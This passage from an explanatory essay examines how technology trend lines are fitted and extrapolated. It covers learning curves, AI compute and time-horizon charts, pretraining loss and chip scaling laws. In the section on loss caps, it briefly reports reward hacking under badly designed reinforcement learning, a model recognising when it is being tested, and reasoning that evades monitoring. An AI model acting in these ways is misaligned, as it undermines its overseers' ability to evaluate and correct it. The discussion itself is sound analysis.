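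Lafond and colleagues therefore combined many products in three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours, mostly for aircraft built at particular plants. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, and the third has monthly price indices for branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much costs changed with cumulative production and how much with time alone.

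| Data | Series used | Exponent, experience only | Exponent with time trend included | Learning rate with time trend included | Time trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 | −0.25 | −0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | −0.19 | −0.11 | 7% | 54% |

In the first row, labour hours fell by 6.6 per cent a month while cumulative production grew by 20.1 per cent a month. Experience accounts for 4.4 points of the monthly fall, which is 20.1 multiplied by the exponent of 0.217. The time trend accounts for the other 2.2 points, a third of the total. The study concludes that experience and the time trend contributed about equally across the three data sets.

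The labour figures are the most convincing because adding a time trend barely changes the exponent. In Nordhaus's data, where production often grew almost exponentially, adding one could change the estimates by more than a factor of ten. The contract prices are much weaker evidence. With time included, the effect of experience on them is not statistically significant, and it disappears when each branch has its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide.

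The researchers also had to estimate manufacturers' pre-war experience. American factories had built roughly 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so for the unit-cost data the researchers credited each model with prior experience equal to 20 per cent of its wartime production. Other assumptions often gave the time trend a larger share, but none they considered plausible raised it above about 70 per cent.

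The time trend in the labour data is a fall of 2.2 per cent a month, or about 23 per cent a year, while labour productivity across a whole economy rarely grows by more than a few per cent a year. This "outside" trend therefore probably includes effects of the war itself, such as new factories and machinery. If military orders paid for those, the estimated exponent understates the effect of the orders. The exponent could also overstate the effect of experience, because the study has no monthly data on research spending, which grew very fast during the war and may account for part of that apparent effect.

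### What the Liberty shipbuilders learned

The Liberty ships show how gains from machinery can look like gains from practice. American yards built 2,458 of these standard cargo vessels between December 1941 and December 1944, according to the wartime data. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by the yards and their workers.

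Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the US National Archives to find out how much the yards had invested in equipment and how good the ships were. The estimated learning rate depended heavily on whether the analysis included investment. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's results imply that earlier work greatly overestimated learning and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from additional capital. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the gain by lowering the quality of the ships.

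Suppose the hours needed to build each ship fall by half over three doublings of cumulative production. An analyst who attributes the whole fall to practice will calculate a learning rate of 21 per cent. If new cranes and welding equipment would have cut the hours by 30 per cent on their own, practice accounts only for the fall from 70 to 50 per cent of the original hours, and the learning rate drops to 11 per cent. The saving in cost is also smaller than the saving in hours suggests, because the new equipment cost money.

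A government that wants cheap ships could invest in equipment at the outset, because equipment can start saving labour as soon as a yard installs it. But a yard gains practice only by building ships, including the expensive early ones.

Studies of individual wartime plants also disagree about whether cumulative production is the right variable. Kazuhiro Mishina accounted for capital at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. He found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, and rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues reply that this finding does not generalise to their data.

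Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by necessity*, offers another explanation for productivity gains in wartime aircraft production. Plants responded to surging demand by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly when they were already close to full capacity. On this account, productivity depends on how close a plant is to full capacity when demand rises, as well as on how many aircraft it has built. The same order would therefore raise productivity less at a plant with idle machines, even if it added just as much to cumulative production.

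### What buying more can achieve

Defenders of the experience curve can accept much of this criticism. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience does cause costs to fall, and they see their results as strong support for governments buying critical technologies to make them cheaper. They use cumulative production as a proxy for everything that grows with it, including research and better management. A buyer may not care which of these lowers the price, as long as the price falls because of its orders.

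Laboratory studies of practice give defenders of Wright's law some further support. People get faster at tasks such as reading inverted text as they repeat them, and in an experiment the improvement cannot cause the repetition. But psychologists still dispute whether the improvement follows a power law or an exponential, and one person's practice is weak evidence about the price of a product made by a whole industry.

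The wartime evidence therefore supports the claim that buying more of a technology makes it cheaper, but not the assumption that buying accounts for the whole slope of a fitted curve. For the product with a measured slope of −0.5, halving the cost again requires four times the cumulative production if experience caused all of the past fall in cost. If experience caused only half of the fall, its own slope is −0.25, and halving the cost through production alone requires 16 times as much. The other causes would also keep lowering the cost without any purchases, which makes waiting more attractive than the fitted curve implies.

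The figure of one half is an average over wartime products, so applying it to solar panels or batteries would be a guess. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while many products that governments now want to make cheaper are redesigned repeatedly. The effect of experience also varied a great deal between wartime products, and some theorists try to derive such differences from the product's design. Lafond and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether a given product's costs have fallen as experience has grown.

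Nobody can make that check for a product with no production history. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) nevertheless uses Wright's curve to project the costs of fusion power plants, including their magnets and lasers, though it also allows for uncertainty about learning. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, a technology's cost generally does not follow the curve before the technology reaches the market, and may even rise at first.

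## Trend lines drawn through record holders

The wartime studies followed one product at a time, so every point on a line represented the same armoured car or ship. Many well-known technology trend lines instead connect different products, each chosen because it was the best of its day. Ray Kurzweil's charts of computing power do this, as do most charts of AI progress. Such a line depends on a supply of new record holders, and it can rise even if the typical product never improves.

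### Envelope curves

In the 1960s, a forecaster could predict a technology's performance 20 years ahead by fitting an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Because a curve fitted to one technology misses any successor that overtakes it, the American physicist Robert Ayres and other forecasters plotted successive technologies together on a semi-log chart. They then drew the curve that touches each S-curve near its top, called the envelope, and extended it. Ayres described the method in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. It still appears in business guides such as MarketingProfs' *Forecasting Guide*, which defines the envelope as the curve that connects the tangents of the individual S-curves.

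Extending the line assumes that better technologies will keep arriving. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. The envelope then rises tenfold per decade, or 26 per cent a year. A technology on a logistic S-curve with early growth rate r and ceiling K grows at the rate r·(1 − y/K) when its performance is y. If each technology's performance doubles every year when it is new, the technology touches the envelope at two thirds of its ceiling, where its growth has slowed to 26 per cent a year, and falls behind the envelope after that.

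The line therefore continues only if someone finds a successor with a higher ceiling on time and can pay for it. If the next technology takes 15 years to arrive instead of ten, growth drops from 26 to 17 per cent a year. If it arrives on time but its ceiling is only three times as high as the last one, growth drops to 12 per cent. The S-curves of existing technologies contain no information about when the next one will arrive or how high its ceiling will be.

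Particle accelerators were a standard example of such a trend. From the 1930s, the highest energy they reached rose about tenfold every six or seven years, although each type of machine levelled off. Then newer machines became too expensive. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 because of its cost, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has held the energy record since 2009.

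In *Turning Point*, a paper about whether exponential growth was coming to an end, Ayres (2006) looked back on his defence of the method. His reason for trusting it was that the economy has a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. That is a sensible starting assumption, and economic growth since the late eighteenth century fits it, but we can't predict from inertia when a trend will end.

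### Records from a crowd that never improves

A record can also rise without any new technology, simply because more people are trying. The argument takes three steps:

1. Let X be the performance of one attempt, and suppose that the chance of ln X exceeding u is e^(−u/s). The scale s measures how far the best attempts stand above the rest.
2. Among N attempts, the expected number above u is N·e^(−u/s). This equals one when u = s·ln N, so the logarithm of the record is roughly s·ln N.
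3. If the total number of attempts grows as N = e^(g·t), then ln N = g·t, and the logarithm of the record is s·g·t.

This is a straight line on a semi-log plot. With s = 0.5 and 40 per cent more attempts each year (g = 0.336), the record doubles about every four years, although the median attempt does not change. New records arrive at random intervals, once every three years on average, and each typically beats the last by about 65 per cent.

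The shape of the tail matters a great deal. The table starts at 100 attempts and compares the exponential tail with a bell curve for ln X that has a standard deviation of 1.

| Year | Attempts so far | Record, exponential tail | Record, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 54 | 30 |
| 20 | 84,000 | 289 | 68 |
| 30 | 2,400,000 | 1,556 | 138 |

The record rises 5.4-fold every decade with the exponential tail. With the bell curve, it rises 2.9-fold in the first decade but only twofold in the third, so the line bends. A physical limit on performance would flatten it completely.

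The record follows a power law, record = N^s, when plotted against the number of attempts N instead of the date. If the attempts are designs for a product and the record is the *lowest* cost, the cost falls as N^(−s). This has the same form as Wright's law, even though the example involves no learning, and s = 0.5 would give a learning rate of 29 per cent.

In real technologies the typical attempt usually improves as well. If its logarithm rises at a rate m, the logarithm of the record rises at m + s·g, and a forecaster can estimate only the sum from the record alone. If the number of attempts per year stops growing, the s·g part slows, but m need not. For example, if m is zero and attempts stay at their year-30 level of 690,000 per year, the next doubling of the record takes about ten years instead of four, and the one after that takes more than 40. To separate the two parts, a forecaster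 needs data on ordinary attempts, which charts of record holders leave out.

### How much computing the largest AI models use

The choice of points can change a trend line's slope as much as the underlying process does, as in estimates of AI training compute. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown about 300,000-fold between the image-recognition system AlexNet and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero.

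AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of training compute for its date, so ending a trend line on it makes the line steeper. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, examined 123 notable models and found that training compute doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era. It gave the largest models since late 2015 a separate, slower trend. Sevilla's research group, Epoch AI, revised the estimate again in 2024.

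| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models since about 2010 | About 6 months | 4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models since late 2015 | About 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable and frontier models | 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5 times |

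OpenAI's trend could not have lasted because it would have become too expensive. Doubling every 3.4 months for nine years multiplies compute by 3.6 billion. Even if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, spending must grow about 160-million-fold. If a training run cost $1 million in 2017, its successor in 2026 would cost $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year is still the usual figure, but it no longer closely matches the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Fourfold annual growth from that figure gives about 3 × 10^27 by late 2026. In December 2026, however, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 operations, in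 many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to better algorithms. He adds that total compute still matters because companies also use it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training.

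Charts of the largest training runs and of the most capable models can contain different models. The difference has legal consequences because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their frontier model rules at 10^26 operations.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known chart of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates it from 228 tasks. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR averages the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks there were too few valid attempts, so an expert estimated the time instead. METR then fits a curve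 to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β shows how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the chance is 50 per cent when log₂(t) = α/β = 6, so the time horizon is 64 minutes. The horizon for 80 per cent success is 13 minutes.

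This formula does not include the release date, so the exponential growth on the chart is purely empirical, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. They accept this growth but dispute that equal steps on the vertical axis mean equal progress. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes turn out to be almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

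METR added models to the chart as they came out, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was rapid but getting harder to measure.

#### The start date and the bend

METR originally estimated that horizons double every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an updated doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. A one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours in two years on the older trend and to 116 hours on the newer one.

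Measurement error in the human times hardly affects this choice. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for the small number of attempts per task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope.

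A fit with a bend always matches past data at least as well as a single straight line, because it has extra numbers to adjust. A researcher who reports a bend therefore has to show that the improvement is worth the extra freedom, and then explain the date. Both steps are difficult here:

- Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found that three had sped up, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, an index of machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. But that index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend.
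- *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the best-fitting bend in METR's chart falls in February or March 2024, while OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September. Several models without the new technique already lie on the faster line.

When a trend line joins record holders from different companies, a change in its slope can also come from just one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's main measure, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the frontier by company and found that only OpenAI had sped up at that point. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took over the frontier.

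Many people attributed the later change to AI agents helping to develop AI. Nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Each company doubled its pace once, so the two changes do not add up to a fourfold acceleration. AI speeding up its own development would be a reason to forecast further acceleration, but a one-off change in training method would not.

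In *dprkay's Shortform*, another forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models several times, for example with only public models or only the Opus series. METR's chart shows a rise of 29 points a year in the recent period. A sudden jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the same data quite well.

The vertical scale is partly a choice. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis) compares the ECI with IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of one point on the scale. Stretching the upper part of such a scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating one without changing the order of the models. According to the post, a bend in both the ECI and the time horizons is also weak confirmation, because the same measurement problem could cause both.

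#### Do the horizons match real work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own staff's work. METR's chart did not cover the newest models, so the comparison used time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80 per cent success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

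Naam attributes the gap to selection, since benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier. A constant gap would not change METR's doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the trend line has the wrong slope for real work as well as the wrong level, though four months is a short period from which to judge.

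Naam's addendum responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may not be the best basis for the comparison, which matters because nobody measured the 26.7 hours directly. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, since the internal data come only from OpenAI and Google. The third is about impossible tasks, which could have a large effect. In the example with a 64-minute horizon, if 15 per cent of tasks are impossible whatever their length, the 50 per cent horizon falls only to 42 minutes, but the 80 per cent horizon falls from 13 minutes to less than 3. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, there is no 80 per cent horizon.

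These objections could account for part of a 33-fold gap, though no published figures show how much. METR's line still describes progress well on tasks that a program can mark, but Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read the line as a forecast of the jobs AI can take over.

### Loss by release date

Time horizons describe finished models. Companies also measure a model's loss after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but they had long kept these losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist published them for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

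*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The published loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

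Two METR researchers and a colleague fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. That ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

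Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. Extrapolating from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, the trend line reaches 0.70 in less than five months with the slope after the bend, but takes almost three years with the slope before it.

The bend has several competing explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If 30 months of steady progress appear within six months, the line falls five times as fast as it would have if each advance had been applied as it was made, but only until the backlog is used up. The newer slope would then be a poor guide to 2027. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim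 to be certain of it.

The measurement could also be at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI switched to a tokenizer that splits text differently in between. If tokens get longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's whole shape is an artefact. The post's author doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

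#### Many recipes, one line

A curve of loss against time looks much like the curves that AI companies use to plan their training runs, but it has a different meaning. In a scaling ladder, researchers keep the recipe fixed, including the data, the design of the network and the training method, and train a series of models with more and more compute. The slope then predicts what more compute will do, because compute is what they changed. (Even the compute-optimal frontier within such an experiment, which selects the best run for each budget, compares models that one team trained in a consistent way.)

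OpenAI may have changed all these things, as well as the amount of compute, between two points on its chart. The horizontal axis is the date, which developers don't control. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis. That plot would be informative, but it would still mix the effects of compute and recipe.

Suppose that under an old recipe, ten times the compute lowers loss from 1.00 to 0.97. A new recipe has 10 per cent less loss at every budget, so the same increase in compute lowers it from 0.90 to 0.873. A company trains the old recipe on one unit of compute and, a year later, the new recipe on ten. An analyst who sees only the two released models will see loss fall from 1.00 to 0.873 and calculate an exponent of −0.059. The exponent under either recipe is −0.013, so the analyst overstates the effect of compute more than fourfold. As in the earlier problem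 of two exponentials, the error arises because recipes improve while budgets grow.

Anthropic's figures show how much the selection of models matters. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published them on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. The two companies used different test data, so only the changes within each series mean anything. Jiqizhixin lists the losses, and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's own announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026):

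| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the internal model replaces Fable 5.2 as the end point, the recent rate nearly doubles to 0.043. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the contrast may arise because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, which makes any later fall look steep.

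### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The advantages of using loss are that it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for successful answers.

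Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss alone as a limit, because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Jiqizhixin reproduces his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
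| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that gains in this skill raised benchmark scores while loss stayed flat.

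In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much progress in models with published weights would continue under a cap on loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of these open models (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75). If the same ratio holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this ratio would hold under an actual cap, when companies would put all their effort into other ways of improving their models.

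Kaplan's next objection is that customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate declines near the end of training. A developer would find it harder to hide a high score on a capability index without making the product worse or lying. A past correlation between loss and capability could therefore weaken as soon as regulators or companies relied on it.

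He also argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards small models with very intensive reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave for high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. However, models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan considers this the smaller risk.

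He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would also check the unreleased models.

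## Three hardware regularities: Dennard scaling, Moore's law and Grosch's law

Charts of AI capability go back only a few years, so nobody knows how their trends will end. Computer hardware has a longer record, and three of its well-known regularities have already weakened or failed. Dennard scaling, the rule that transistors can shrink without making a chip run hotter, follows from physics. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, began as a line through five data points and became a schedule for the industry. Grosch's law, the claim that computing power rises as the square of a computer's cost, rests mainly on rental prices from the 1950s and 1960s.

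### Dennard scaling: exponents that nobody had to fit

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate, which sits on a thin insulating layer, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when an engineer divides every dimension of the transistor, including the insulator's thickness, and every voltage by a factor k, and multiplies the concentration of doping atoms (the impurities that control how silicon conducts) by k.

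Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field stays the same and electrons move as fast as before. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The current I per unit of width does not change, and the device is k times narrower, so I falls to 1/k.
2. Capacitance C, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls to 1/k² and thickness to 1/k, so C falls to 1/k.
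3. The delay of a circuit is proportional to V·C/I, which falls to 1/k.
4. The power of a circuit is V·I, which falls to 1/k². Its area falls by the same factor, so the power per unit of area does not change.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | k = 1.41 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/k³ | 0.35 | 0.008 |
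| Circuits per unit of area | k² | 2 | 25 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 1.41, a chip of the same size holds twice as many circuits, each 41 per cent faster, and gives off no more heat. Delay, power and energy are power laws in transistor length, with exponents of 1, 2 and 3 that can be derived without measuring a series of chips.

Dennard and colleagues then deliberately varied the input by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, a factor of five. When they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of current curves nearly coincided. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they were unsure of the channel length, and in other devices electrons moved about 10 per cent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon.

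The wires between transistors benefit less from shrinking. When every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of k, its resistance rises by a factor of k and its capacitance falls by the same factor, so signals cross it no faster than before.

Dennard and colleagues also identified the property that would later stop the scaling. A transistor is "off" when its gate voltage is below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on size. At room temperature, a tenfold reduction takes at least 0.06 volts and often nearer 0.1. If it takes 0.1 volts, a transistor with a threshold of 0.4 volts passes one 10,000th of its threshold current when switched off. After two more shrinks by a factor of 1.41, the threshold is 0.2 volts and the transistor passes one hundredth. Dennard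 and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by k as well, but electrons move more freely in the cold, so the current would no longer follow the scaling rule.

In 1974 this was a concern mainly for memory chips. By the mid-2000s a processor had hundreds of millions of leaking transistors, and the insulator had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Manufacturers could no longer lower the threshold voltage. A transistor switches quickly only if its operating voltage is well above its threshold, so they could not lower the operating voltage much either. The chip company Rambus gives this as the reason power no longer stays constant from one generation to the next.

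Switching power is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock speed. If circuits shrink by a factor of k while the voltage stays fixed, each circuit's capacitance falls by a factor of k and the number of circuits per unit of area rises by k². Heat per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of k at the old clock speed. If the clock also speeds up by a factor of k, heat per unit of area rises by k², so it doubles each time circuits shrink by a factor of 1.41.

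Clock speeds therefore stalled at around 3.5 gigahertz soon after 2000. They had risen from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 7,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors briefly reach about 6. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

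Dennard scaling is still a structural law, because it describes what follows if voltage falls in step with size. The law can still be refuted, because Dennard and colleagues stated this condition in advance and anyone can check it by measuring the voltage, without looking at the heat or the clock speed. Its defenders therefore can't blame every failure on a broken condition. An engineer could use the formulas to work out that chips would either overheat or stop getting faster if voltage stopped keeping pace, which a forecaster couldn't have learned from the chart of clock speeds alone.

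### Moore's law: a forecast that became a schedule

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. This fits the period up to the mid-2000s. Transistor counts have kept rising since then without Dennard scaling, but designers have had to hold clock speeds down and leave parts of a chip idle at any moment. Mark Bohr of Intel, quoted by Rambus, credits new materials and new transistor shapes for continued progress.

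Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his 1965 forecast on five data points. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and the other four were chips from 1962 to 1965, which grew from about 8 components to about 64. Moore looked for the size of chip that made each component cheapest, not the largest chip anyone could build. On a semi-log plot, the points lay close to a straight line that represented a doubling in components every year. He extended the line to about 65,000 components in 1975, extrapolating by a further factor of 1,000 from data that covered a factor of 64.

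The forecast came roughly true, but in 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, partly because designers had already used up most of the empty space between components. His colleague David House later gave 18 months as the doubling time for chip speed. People have called all three figures Moore's law, but over ten years, doubling every year implies growth of about 1,000-fold, doubling every two years about 32-fold, and doubling every 18 months about 100-fold.

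From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. It gave dates for each new generation of chips. Each generation's features were to be about 30 per cent smaller than the last's, which halves the area of a component. Such a schedule is valuable because chipmakers rely on other companies for printing equipment, chemicals and testing machines. These suppliers must invest years ahead, and they lose money if their products are ready long before or after everyone else's.

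The schedule also affected the pace of miniaturisation, unlike a line fitted to record times for the mile, which has no effect on how fast people run. The 1994 edition scheduled 180-nanometre features for 2001. Companies raced to beat that date, and the 1997 edition brought it forward to 1999.

A shared target can count as a mechanism for the timing of each generation, because it explains why hundreds of companies moved in step and why the steps were so even. It does not explain why the next generation was possible. Coordination was not enough to meet the roadmap's targets for clock speed, for example. The 2001 edition called for about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and almost 29 in 2016. The companies had the same reasons to coordinate on these targets as on those for size, but they missed them by a wide margin because the voltage had stopped falling.

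Moore's law held while engineers could still shrink the components, customers would pay for the next generation of factories, and companies kept investing on a common timetable. The formula includes only the date, not these conditions. The law has more of a mechanism behind it than a fitted envelope does, but that mechanism sets the pace only while further progress is physically possible and funded.

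Evidence on the present pace depends heavily on what is measured. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked the performance of computer components relative to their price, with data added until January 2021, by which time the trends showed a "dramatic slowdown". Price for performance is related to Moore's law but is a different quantity. The names of chip generations can't show the pace either, because they no longer match the size of anything on the chip. Algorithmica's *Modern Hardware* describes them as closer to a marketing term. A chart of "7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres" against the year would show steady shrinking regardless of how transistor sizes had changed.

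Transistor counts are more informative. Nvidia's V100 processor of 2017 had 21.1 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, about as large as the printing equipment can make. Its B200 of 2024 had 208 billion on two pieces of roughly that size, joined in one package. The count per package doubled about every 2.1 years, in line with Moore's revised forecast, but the count per piece of silicon doubled only about every three years. Moore's original count differed from both because it depended on the cost of each component.

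### Grosch's law: a slope of 2 with several possible causes

Herbert Grosch, an early American computer specialist, wrote in 1953 that calculating ten times as cheaply requires a machine a hundred times as fast. If the cost of each calculation falls as S^(−0.5), where S is speed, the cost of running the whole machine rises as S·S^(−0.5), or S^0.5. Speed then rises as the square of cost, so doubling the budget buys four times the speed, and a log-log plot of speed against cost has a slope of 2.

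Grosch recalled in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that he had drawn the line in 1949 or 1950 through a few points that included log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and the early computer ENIAC. The costs of the one-off machines were "the wildest kind of guesswork". (He also remembered using semi-log paper, on which a power law would not be straight.)

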